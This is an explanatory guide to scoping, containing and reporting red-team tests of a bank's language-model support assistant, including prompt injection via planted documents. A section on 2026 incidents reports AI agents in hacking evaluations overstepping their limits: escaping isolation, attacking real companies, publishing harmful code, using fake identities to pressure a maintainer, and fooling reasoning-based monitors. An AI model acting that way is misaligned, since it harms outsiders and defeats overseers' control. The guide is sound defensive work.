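The reporting terms set how often testers give updates and how they report urgent findings. For a month-long penetration test, Scarfone and colleagues suggest weekly meetings, with daily reports while the attacks are under way. The signatures come last, and testers who later want to depart from the rules must get permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or whoever is in command.

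### Choices that change the result

A client can fill in every field of the scope document and still buy the wrong test. The client has to choose where the test runs, who knows about it, what the testers know, and whether the system's tools are real or simulated.

Attacking the live assistant tests the system that customers use. It can also slow the service and set off real countermeasures, and if the system learns from its conversations, it will learn from the attacks too. The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts a staging environment (a copy kept for testing) where live testing is too difficult, but warns that results may differ. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, which a careful engineer can reproduce in a copy. For the bank, it is probably best to run most of the test on a closely matched copy and then try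 the successful attacks a few times on the live assistant. However, if both versions call the provider's model through one account, heavy testing of the copy could use up the allowance that the live assistant depends on.

Scarfone and colleagues observe that administrators who know about a test sometimes tighten settings while it runs and loosen them afterwards, and that unannounced tests avoid this. Secrecy has its own risks, as the case of the two testers jailed in Iowa shows. GitLab, a software company that tests its own systems, manages these risks through its published *Red Team Rules of Engagement*. A secret operation needs approval from the leadership of the incident response team, the senior manager responsible for the red team, and a small group of "trusted participants". If a manager asks through the proper channel whether some suspicious activity is a test, the red team pauses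 all secret work until it can answer. The team may then continue the operation secretly or openly, give up the systems that the defenders found, or end the operation.

The Japan AI Safety Institute takes the opposite approach, advising testers to notify the people affected and ask for alerts to be suppressed where necessary. This works for testing whether the assistant fails, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice an attack. The bank's decision concerns refunds, so it should tell its defenders about this test and plan a secret one for later. For the announced test, it should suppress only the alerts. If it also turns off the filters that block suspicious messages, the testers will be attacking a weaker assistant than the one customers use.

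The bank also has to choose whether to show testers the system instructions. Testing without them is called black-box testing, and it puts testers in the position of a real outsider. Black-box testing is usually the only kind possible for a commercial model, though the bank can still reveal everything it wrote itself. Testers who have read the instructions can go straight to the weak points. A real attacker would start without the instructions but may have months to work out what they contain, while the testers have two weeks. The bank could withhold the instructions for the first three days and then hand them over, which would show how much an outsider can discover and what else is wrong.

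Testers can replace a real tool with a stub, which records each request and returns a prepared answer. A stub lets them attempt thousands of refunds without moving any money, and its log shows which account and amount the model passed on. But it cannot show whether the real refund tool would have checked the request and refused it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing that check separately, without a language model. The bank could use a stub for the conversations, send direct requests to the real tool, and finish with a few complete attacks on dummy accounts.

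### Where the listed systems end

A list of permitted systems works when testers choose each machine they access. In a language-model system, the software selects some of those machines, so a tester who uses only the chat window can cause effects far outside it.

Suppose a tester plants a false refund policy in the bank's document store. If the live assistant searches the same store, a customer who asks about refunds may get the false policy. If the staff handbook also draws on that store, the policy reaches people who have never used the assistant. Retrieval can also expose data to the tester. OWASP AI Exchange regards a search component as having failed as soon as it returns a passage that the user has no right to see, even if the model then declines to repeat it. By that standard, a tester can receive forbidden data, for example in the logs, even when the chat window shows a refusal.

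An assistant's memory can prolong the effects of a test. An instruction stored on Tuesday may affect a conversation on Friday, after the tester has reported the case as finished. If several users share a memory, the instruction may affect someone else's conversation.

Tools can take a test furthest beyond the bank's own systems. The bank's table of permissions shows that the refund tool calls the payment company, and an assistant that can send email might email a real customer on a tester's behalf. If the assistant can open web pages, a planted link could lead it to a stranger's server.

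Before it writes the target field, the bank should therefore trace every path from the chat window to the last system that path reaches. For each path, the bank should state in the scope where the test ends and what enforces that limit, such as a separate document store, an empty memory for every run, or a stub that receives requests meant for the payment company. The scope should still forbid testers to affect real customers, but testers may be unable to tell when they are doing so.

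### What the client cannot permit

Some limits apply whatever the client signs, most clearly the ban on child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing such images is a crime, and a testing contract provides no defence. *AI pentest scoping playbook*, an otherwise useful practitioner's post by Devansh, proposes a rule against generating illegal content "unless explicitly scoped for red teaming". That exception is wrong for this material, because a client cannot authorise what the criminal law forbids.

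DIGIT reported that criminal liability under this prohibition had kept developers from testing whether their models could produce such images, so people could act only after the images existed. In the House of Lords on 27 November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson introduced amendments to create a defence for authorised people who test technologies for this material, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

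Even after Royal Assent, testers need regulations in force and authorisation under them before they can lawfully start. A UK government policy paper describes the clause as a power for the Secretary of State to make regulations, which may then provide defences for the people they authorise. In August 2026 the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked another section, on child sexual abuse image-generators in England and Wales, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. A bank with a text assistant has little reason to seek authorisation. It should forbid any attempt to obtain the material, ask the model provider what it does to prevent it, and list the subject in the report as untested. The Japan AI Safety Institute likewise recommends that the report document any high-risk scenario that the team dropped for social or other reasons.

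The rules must also cover accidental output of illegal material. Testers normally take a screenshot when an attack succeeds, as the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends, but a screenshot of illegal material is another copy of it. When an attack produces such material, testers should instead stop, copy and forward nothing, and telephone the named lawyer.

Other people's data is a more common problem. The bank controls its customers' records, but it owes those customers duties that a contract with a testing firm doesn't remove. The records of the provider's other clients are off limits, as the permission table shows. Scarfone and colleagues warned in 2008 that captured network traffic might contain outsiders' data or employees' personal data, and recommended that lawyers address this before the test. The same advice applies to conversation logs. Using dummy records removes most of the need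 to see real ones. If a real record appears anyway, the tester should stop there, because one is enough to prove the leak.

### How many times to run each attack

The bank's testers plan 120 cases, each a payload aimed at one forbidden result. They will run each case 20 times, for a total of 2,400 conversations. If a conversation uses 6,000 tokens on average, counting input and output, the tests will use 14.4 million tokens. At an invented price of £5 per million tokens, that costs £72.

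People's time costs far more. If a tester needs three minutes to read and score each conversation, 2,400 conversations take 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour days. Software can do much of the scoring when the result is a refund request in a stub's log, but someone has to read the replies in which the assistant only hints at a confidential policy.

Long conversations can also push token use well above the estimate. In many systems the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. Suppose the instructions and retrieved passages take 2,000 tokens and each exchange adds another 400. Over ten turns the model processes 42,000 tokens, seven times the average in the budget. A client who sets a token limit without allowing for this may unintentionally rule out long conversations.

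Whether 20 runs are enough depends on how rare a failure the bank wants to find. Let *p* be the chance that a payload succeeds on any one run. The chance that it fails is then 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails on all *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other outcome the testers see at least one success, so the chance of detecting the weakness is

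1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a payload works 5% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The testers would miss it more than a third of the time. If all 120 cases had a weakness of that size, the report would list about 43 of them as clean. If a payload works 1% of the time, 20 runs have only about an 18% chance of revealing it.

Testers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of detecting a weakness that appears in 1% of runs. The chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.99^*n*, which falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. Raising just ten refund cases from 20 runs each to 299 would add 2,790 conversations and 16.7 million tokens, and more than double the budget.

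That many runs may still be worth the money. The same formula applies to attackers, so a thief who can try 299 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one refund from a payload that nearly always fails. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes because testers seldom see them. It makes sense to concentrate the runs on cases that could lose money or reveal private data, and to do fewer on those that would only embarrass the bank.

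The formula assumes that runs are independent, and they may not be. If the assistant remembers the first attempt, the second takes place under different conditions. If the software stores and reuses replies, 20 runs may produce one result repeated 20 times. Testers should clear the memory between runs and switch off this reuse where they can. Even then, the formula covers only one payload against one version of the system, whereas a real attacker who fails 20 times will usually change the wording.

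### Clauses for the bank

The bank's document might contain the following terms, with the names, version numbers and accounts in an annex.

1. The head of payments will use the results to decide whether the assistant may continue to issue refunds without staff approval, and will record that decision within ten working days of the final report.
2. The testers will attack the staging copy of the support assistant, in the versions and settings listed in the annex. The bank will report any change on the day it happens, and the testers will separate the results from before and after it.
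3. The testers will use only the dummy customer accounts in the annex. They may send messages of any wording, over any number of turns, unless clause 6 forbids it.
4. The testers may add documents to the staging policy store. Each document will carry a reference number, and the testers will remove them all by the last day. The bank will check that none remains in the search index or cache.
5. A stub will replace the refund tool. On the last two days, the testers may use the real tool with dummy accounts, up to a total of £500.
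6. The testers will not try to obtain sexual material involving children or the records of any real person. They will not attack the systems of the model provider, cloud company or payment company, contact the bank's customers, or try to overload any service.
7. The testers may run 2,400 conversations, use 14.4 million tokens, and start no more than 60 conversations an hour. The head of payments may approve up to 2,790 further conversations for refund cases, with the tokens they need.
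8. A case succeeds if the refund tool or its stub receives a request that the written policy forbids, or if the assistant reveals an invented balance to the wrong dummy customer. The testers will report the number of successes and the number of runs for every case.
9. The testers will stop immediately if they see a real person's data, if an effect reaches a system outside the annex, or if the duty manager tells them to. Only the duty manager or her deputy may restart the test, in writing.
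10. If illegal material appears, the testers will not copy, photograph or forward it, and will telephone the bank's lawyer.
11. The testers will telephone the duty manager within one hour of confirming a way to take real money or data. They will send a short report each day, and the final report will list everything in scope that they did not test.
12. Only the people who signed this document may change it, and they must do so in writing.

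The payment company must agree to clause 5, even at £500, and the provider must accept the volume in clause 7. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to respect any limit on the number of queries in a commercial licence, and to avoid sending even one request heavy enough to exhaust the service. The success rule in clause 8 is deliberately specific, because a rule such as "The assistant behaves unsafely" would leave the parties arguing over the meaning of "unsafely" after they had seen the results.

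### Whether rules make a test predictable

Some testers will object that real criminals sign no agreement and also attack at weekends. They will add that defenders can learn what is coming from the 12 clauses, and that a tester who follows the clauses may find only what the client already expected. They are partly right, because clause 6 shows defenders that nobody will contact the bank's customers, and a criminal might begin by doing so.

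TAIRC replies that the rules should fix the decision, target, authority, safety limits, evidence and escalation, and otherwise leave the testers free. This is mostly right. Clause 3 permits any wording over any number of turns, which gives most testers more freedom to devise attacks than they could use in two weeks. The test becomes predictable when the document prescribes the prompts, or when the team that built the assistant sees the list of cases beforehand and patches those 120 inputs. The builders may need to know the dates and limits, but not the payloads.

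The list of cases can also become a script that the testers simply follow. The Japan AI Safety Institute regards prepared attacks as a starting point and expects testers to adapt them to the system's responses. The bank could leave 30 of its 120 cases blank for ideas the testers have after seeing how the assistant behaves. If a promising idea falls outside the rules, the testers can ask a signatory for permission. Some attacks will remain off limits, and the report should include this limitation, because a clean result is not evidence that the system can resist attacks that weren't tried.

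### Scoping errors and their consequences

A bad scope usually causes trouble months after the parties sign it, when somebody tries to rely on the report. Devansh describes several of these scoping errors and complains that clients buy a few prompt tests and then declare the system secure.

| Error in the scope | How it appears later |
|---|---|
| It covers the website around the assistant and leaves out the model | The report lists ordinary web flaws, and then a customer talks the assistant into a refund |
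| It covers the model and leaves out the tools | The report praises the model's refusals, but the refund tool pays anyone whose request gets through |
| It omits the document store | Someone edits a policy page, and the assistant repeats the false policy to customers |
| It allows only single messages | The assistant refuses on the first turn and gives way on the tenth |
| It assumes that the provider has dealt with security | The model works as intended, but the bank's software acts on its output without checking it |
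| It does not record versions and settings | A retest gives a different result, and nobody can tell whether the fix worked or the model changed |
| It gives nobody the power to restart | The testers stop for a false alarm on Thursday and lose the rest of the week |
| It provides for one test before launch | The bank adds a tool in the spring and still relies on a report from the previous autumn |

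Length is a weak test of a scope document. Devansh thinks a proper one runs to 10 or 20 pages and that a shorter one must be missing something, but a consultant can fill 20 pages with standard text about network ports. The bank would learn more by giving the draft to an engineer who didn't help write it and asking where a document planted on Monday could end up by Friday. If the engineer names a system that isn't in the annex, the draft needs more work.

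## Keeping the test within its limits

The signed scope describes the system the bank intends the testers to attack. On the first morning, somebody has to check that the engineers set up the system as described. For the next two weeks, the testers and the bank have to notice if the test goes outside the scope.

### Checks before the first attack

Under the bank's rules, a stub replaces the refund tool, and the staging policy store is separate from the live one. The testers can check both with harmless requests. A tester asks the test copy of the assistant to refund a penny to a dummy customer, and an engineer confirms that the stub logged the request and the payment company received nothing. The tester then puts a document that defines a made-up word in the staging store and asks the live assistant what the word means. If it gives the document's definition, the stores are connected. The engineer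 should also try to open an outside web page from the test copy, and the attempt should fail.

Invented names need checking too. Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers gave a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real web domain. They usually check for such overlaps but missed this one. Irregular now wants to check again before every run, because people constantly register new domains. The bank's dummy customers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A plausible email address invented for a customer may belong to a real person, who could then receive a message about a refund. Addresses ending in example.com avoid this, because nobody can register that domain.

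### While the test runs

The bank needs to tell the testers' messages from a thief's. The testers can mark each request, but the mark should go in the technical data sent with the message, not in the text, because the model reads the text and may respond differently to a message labelled as a test. In a secret test, only the few people who know about it should be able to look up the mark.

GitLab's red team keeps operator logs of its techniques, with times and source addresses. The company can also audit the team through the monitoring it would use to investigate a real attacker. With both records, it can compare what the testers meant to do with what the system logged. When testing a language model, the testers should save whole conversations, including failed attempts. TAIRC points out that a screenshot is weak evidence because it may leave out earlier messages or retries that changed the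 outcome.

The short daily report can cover how many runs the testers have used, which planted documents are still in the store, and what they will try tomorrow. In return, the bank can mention any alert it cannot explain. GitLab's red team sometimes delays reporting a vulnerability it has exploited, to see whether the defenders notice. It tells the incident responders immediately if the flaw is publicly exposed, realistically exploitable, and likely to disrupt the business or expose sensitive data. The bank's one-hour rule is stricter, which makes sense for an announced test because nobody is measuring whether the defenders notice.

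When GitLab's testers suspect that they have affected a production system, they pause the related activity and immediately tell everyone who knows about the operation. They call in the security or infrastructure team if necessary, and look for the root cause once the incident is over. A test of a language-model system can continue after the testers stop typing, because automated prompts may still be in a queue and the assistant can still retrieve planted documents. To pause the test, the testers have to empty the queue and remove the documents from the search index.

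Cleaning up means removing the planted documents, stored memories, dummy accounts and passwords that the testers used. The testers should first save a copy of each document with its reference number, then search for those numbers to see whether anything remains. They should do some of this work between runs, because a document left over from Tuesday could make Wednesday's payload look more successful than it was. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a worse case. One AI system under test left accounts and other material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing them. Other systems under test later found the material and used it.

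### What testers have to read

If the scope includes checking whether the bank's assistant can produce abuse or encourage self-harm, testers have to spend hours asking for such material and reading the results. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that this work can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically. They are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but do not measure how well these work.

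Testers can hardly give informed consent if the firm tells them only that they "may encounter harmful content". The firm should list the subjects before it assigns the work, and a tester who declines one should be able to move to the refund cases without losing pay. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated methods to reduce how much harmful material people have to read. The daily call is a convenient time to ask whether anyone wants to change tasks. If a tester has had to telephone the bank's lawyer about illegal material, the firm should offer them support the same day.

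### When testers reach something they should not

If a real customer's balance appears in a tester's chat window, the tester stops and writes down the time, the account used, the conversation's reference number and the kind of data that appeared. The note should leave out the customer's name and balance, since the bank can find them in its own logs. The tester then calls the duty manager. The team can measure the attack's success rate later with dummy customers.

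If the testers reach a system that is not on the list, they should record its address and what they sent, and then leave it alone. They should not log in to find out who owns it, or delete a file they accidentally created there, because either would mean accessing the computer again without authorisation. The duty manager should contact the owner, who can decide how to clean up. AISI worked with GitHub's staff to remove the material its test had left on GitHub.

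Signs of a real intruder can be hard to recognise during a test, because everyone expects strange activity. A tester might find a document in the policy store with instructions for the assistant to send customers to an unfamiliar website. If the document has no reference number and is not in anyone's log, the tester should assume that an intruder put it there. All testing should then stop, so that the bank's investigators do not have to separate the testers' attacks from the intruder's. The tester should leave the document in place and report it by telephone, because the intruder may be reading the project's messages. The incident team may want to remove the document within minutes, but it should preserve a copy first.

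### When the bank must report a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has its own version, defines a personal data breach as any breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data. Article 33 requires the organisation that controls the data to notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well.

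A tester's access to real data is not always a breach, because a bank can authorise a contractor to work with real records within the terms of a suitable contract. But this bank's rules forbid testers to seek any real person's records, so it would be hard to argue that it had authorised a tester to see a customer's balance. The risk to the customer is probably low if one tester with a duty of confidentiality saw one balance and stopped. The bank may then only have to record the breach internally, as the GDPR requires for every breach.

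The tester has also shown that any customer might have been able to do the same, so the bank should search its logs for earlier conversations in which the live assistant gave out someone else's data. If it finds one, a stranger with no duty of confidentiality has the data, and the bank is much more likely to have to notify the regulator.

The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so a bank that becomes aware of a breach at 5 p.m. on Friday has until 5 p.m. on Monday. Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. A testing firm that handles personal data on the bank's behalf must report a breach to the bank without undue delay, so it should not wait for the daily report. If the bank does not yet know everything, it can tell the regulator what it knows and send the rest later. Financial regulators may also set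 shorter deadlines.

If the data belongs to another company's customers, that company has to decide whether to notify anyone, and it can do that only if somebody tells it what happened.

### The tests that reached outsiders in 2026

In 2026, several authorised tests reached organisations that had not agreed to take part. These tests measured how well AI models could hack, rather than how a deployed assistant behaved. Each model worked as an agent, choosing and carrying out its own actions over many steps. A typical task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The organisers had turned off filters that normally block hacking. The bank therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often its support assistant will misbehave. Like the organisers, though, it would have to contain its tests and answer to outsiders.

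On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The runs used environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

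In four of the runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

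Anthropic and Irregular had both agreed to the exercise, but neither could give permission on behalf of a real company that happened to have the same name as an invented one. The same misunderstanding could also arise in an ordinary test if the client and the testing firm each assume the other has isolated the system. The bank's rules should name one person to check the isolation and another to confirm the result.

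In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning referred to the real internet as a simulation. It now considers the models' reasoning biased, because they had considerable evidence that the systems were real, and describes their behaviour as reckless. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

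The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went unnoticed even longer, until August. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is fair because Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

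Meta and Google also had cases involving Irregular. Irregular does not name its customers, but it says the exercise with the unlucky company name affected a few of them and the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Its instructions gave the models the correct internal addresses for the simulated target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within those addresses. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even a rate that low is a concern given how many simulations these companies run. An event with a 1-in-10,000 chance per run has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 runs.

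OpenAI had meant to keep its tests isolated, but its models found ways around the controls. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the models compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned channel during the incident.

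Earlier in this case, OpenAI says in its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI took the service offline. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The on-call staff correctly identified the source of the alert, but this did not show that the activity was within the test's limits. When the bank's defenders trace an alert to the testers, they should still check the activity against the scope.

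AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

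The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary. The internet access it gave them was too broad, since an agent can download tools without being able to write to strangers. The bank's scope document should state both whether a connection is open and what a tester may use it for.

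### When the tester's tool is an agent

The bank's testers may want to use their own agent to write payloads, read the assistant's replies and decide what to try next. An agent cannot sign the rules of engagement or pay for damage, so the firm that starts it should answer for its actions as it would for an employee's. The contract should say so, because the criminal law may not settle the matter. If the agent accessed a third party's server, the tester may have neither intended the access nor known about it. In Britain that might prevent a conviction, but the damage to the server would remain, and the tester would find it harder to claim ignorance if it happened again.

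If the bank supplies a wrong address or connects the test copy to a live system, it should not be able to blame the agent. The contract can make the bank responsible for the accuracy of the target list and the firm responsible for everything the agent does with it. Each run also needs a named person who watches it and can end it.

Clear instructions to the agent help. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident and added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the agent is told it has no internet access and then finds that it does, it may treat real systems as part of a simulation.

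Instructions are still too weak to rely on alone. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. When it reran the case in which a model had stopped on its own, the model usually continued the attack.

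The firm should therefore enforce the important limits outside the agent, where the agent cannot change them. The bank's test might use the following controls.

| Limit in the bank's rules | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Attack only the staging assistant | A firewall that lets the agent connect to the assistant and to the agent's own model, and blocks everything else |
| Use only dummy accounts | Passwords that work for those accounts alone, stored outside the agent's machine |
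| Start no more than 60 conversations an hour | A separate program that counts conversations and holds back the rest |
| Request no more than £500 in real refunds | A cap in the refund tool |
| Stop when the duty manager says so | A switch that cuts the agent's connection |
| Finish on the last day | Passwords that expire that evening |

The firewall is the most important of these. Anthropic now asks evaluators to block internet access by default in hacking tests and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. This is probably excessive for an agent that can only send chat messages, but sensible for one that can write and run code.

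Agents also seem more likely to stray when they cannot complete a task. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel. Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that every task has a solution. The bank cannot do that, because nobody knows whether the assistant can be tricked into a refund until someone does it. It can instead limit the number of attempts and tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable.

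A person cannot read thousands of conversations as they happen, so the firm will probably need software to watch the agent. Irregular found this difficult, because an agent in a hacking exercise is supposed to do suspicious things and ordinary monitoring flags many of them. Anthropic found that monitors relying on an agent's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The bank's case is easier because its testers' agent needs few connections. The monitor can end the run whenever the agent tries to make any other connection, without judging whether the attempt looks malicious.

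The agent may also follow an instruction that a tester wrote for the assistant, because it reads the assistant's replies, which can include passages from documents the testers planted. The testers should record which documents are in the store during each run so they can tell whether one of their own payloads caused the agent's behaviour.

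## Reporting a successful attack to the client's security team

On the fourth day of the bank's test, a tester persuades the assistant to request a £100 refund that the written policy forbids. The bank has lost nothing, because the test replaces the refund tool with a stub that only records the request. But customers are using almost the same assistant, and the testers won't finish their report for more than a week.

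### From the first alert to the retest

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to share a serious and urgent flaw at once instead of saving it for the report. The bank's rules require a phone call within an hour of confirming a way to take real money. The tester has not quite confirmed one, because the attack has reached only the stub, but should call anyway and explain what remains unproven. An engineer can then read the real tool's code that afternoon, whereas the testers are not allowed to use the tool itself until the last two days.

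On the phone, the tester needs to explain what the attack achieves, whether an ordinary customer could do the same today, and what would stop it. The duty manager can switch off refunds without seeing the payload, so the tester should leave it out of the call and any follow-up message. The bank's staff then get more details in stages.

| Stage | When | Who at the bank receives it | What they do |
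|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within an hour | Duty manager, who tells the head of payments and the refund tool's engineer | Decide whether to switch off refunds or have staff approve each one |
| Confirmed finding | Within a day or two | Security team and the engineers who will make the repair | Reproduce the attack, agree its severity and start the repair |
| Full report | After the test | Head of security, head of payments and the owner of each affected component | Correct factual errors, set priorities and make the decision the test was for |
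| Retest result | After the repair | Everyone who received the original finding | Close the finding or reopen it |

An alert becomes a confirmed finding when a second tester repeats the attack in a fresh session and gets the same forbidden result. This check matters most when software scored the attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans wrongly count many failed attacks as successes, so experts have to check the results by hand. OWASP's criteria for choosing AI red-teaming firms include human verification of severe findings as a core expectation, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

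The bank can start the repair before the full report arrives. The Japanese guide distinguishes emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. The bank could switch off refunds on the day of the call, bring them back with staff approval the next morning, and later rewrite the refund tool so that it checks every request against the policy.

Under the guide, the managers of the tested system review the testers' report for factual errors. They then write their own final report, which adds the business impact and goes to senior management if necessary. The managers know things the testers don't, such as how many refunds the bank pays in a week, but they also have the strongest reason to understate the flaw. The head of payments should therefore also receive the testers' own summary.

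The guide's sequence has another weakness for a client that hires an outside firm, because the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan, before anyone has retested the repair. By the time of the retest, the firm's testers may be working for somebody else or may have destroyed the records they need to repeat the attack. The bank should include the retest in the original contract and let the testers keep those records until it is over.

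### Versions for developers, executives and auditors

A developer has to find where the assistant went wrong, so the developer's version needs the whole conversation and the software's logs. The versions for executives and auditors don't need the payload. An executive needs enough information to make a decision. A useful one-page version for the head of payments might state that a customer could get refunds the policy forbids, that the attack worked in 7 of 50 attempts, and that staff should approve refunds until a retest is complete. An auditor needs evidence that the bank tested what it claimed to test, assigned each flaw to a named person, and checked the repair.

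Commercial products already divide their output by reader. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a spreadsheet of every attack attempt for security practitioners and a PDF for executives. OWASP's 2026 Manual separates executive, engineering and compliance readers, according to NeuralTrust. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* says that audit preparation stalls when findings exist only as technical records. HackerOne sells a remedy for this problem, but an auditor would probably struggle to work from 2,400 chat logs.

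Each version of the report should give the same finding number, success count and severity. If the engineers read that the attack succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts and the board reads that it is "a theoretical weakness", somebody has made a decision about the bank's risk without admitting it.

Readers who did not follow the test also need the figures explained. Technology Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns that raw figures may give an inaccurate picture of safety, and suggests that companies publishing results mention any change in method since the previous period. If testers found three working attacks last year and nine this year, the assistant may have got worse, or this year's testers may have tried each attack more times.

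### What a finding has to contain

The refund payload succeeds 14% of the time, so an engineer who tries it twice has about a 74% chance (0.86 × 0.86) of seeing the assistant refuse both times. The engineer may then close the finding as a mistake. If the report included the number of attempts and successes, the engineer would know to try about 20 times, which gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

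TAIRC recommends keeping enough context for an independent reviewer to understand a finding and, where lawful and safe, reproduce it. The record for the bank's refund case might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and class | R-07: persuasion over several turns that leads the assistant to misapply the refund policy |
| Version and settings | Staging copy, with the model version, system instructions, filters and sampling settings, and the date of each run |
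| Tester's access | One dummy customer account, without sight of the system instructions |
| Conversation record | Every message, retrieved passage and tool request from all 50 attempts, in a restricted annex |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant refuses, because the policy allows no refund after 30 days |
| Observed behaviour | The assistant asks the refund tool to pay £100 |
| Attempts and successes | 50 attempts and 7 successes, each in a new session with an empty memory |
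| Harm | Up to £100 for each success; the real tool paid a dummy account when the testers tried it |
| Detection | Not tested, because the bank had suppressed its alerts |
| Severity | High, with the reason in words |
| Suggested fix | The refund tool checks the purchase date before it pays |
| Limits | English only, one model version and one way of wording the request |

The report should cite a written rule for the expected behaviour. Otherwise the developer can reply that the assistant was being generous, and the disagreement becomes a matter of taste.

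The record should include the 43 failures so that an engineer can compare them with the seven successes. For example, the search component might have returned an out-of-date policy page in all seven successes and the current page in most of the failures. That would suggest a fault in the document store, which an engineer could not identify from one successful conversation.

"Attempt" also needs a definition. In this record, it means a whole conversation. If each conversation had six messages and the testers counted messages, the same result would be 7 out of 300, or about 2%. TAIRC notes that a large count of attacks gives false precision when it includes duplicate prompts or when success is not clearly defined.

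An engineer can reproduce a finding in two ways. The first is to replay the log, with the recorded model replies and tool responses, which shows exactly what happened during the test and gives the same result every time. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's criteria for vendors ask for logs that allow such replays of multi-step attacks. The second is to send the tester's messages to the assistant again to see whether the attack still works. This can test a repair, which a replay cannot, but the result may vary between runs.

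Testers usually suggest a fix. Even if the developers know a better one, the suggestion is useful because it shows where the testers think the fault lies. For example, "tell the assistant more firmly to follow the policy" and "make the refund tool check the date" reflect different views of what went wrong.

### Rating severity

Security teams rank flaws so that they can repair the worst ones first. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its severity ratings to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports. It rates a prompt injection (an instruction from an attacker that the model wrongly follows) by what it lets the attacker do. The flaw is Critical if the attacker can extract another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the flaw is Important, one step down.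 If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

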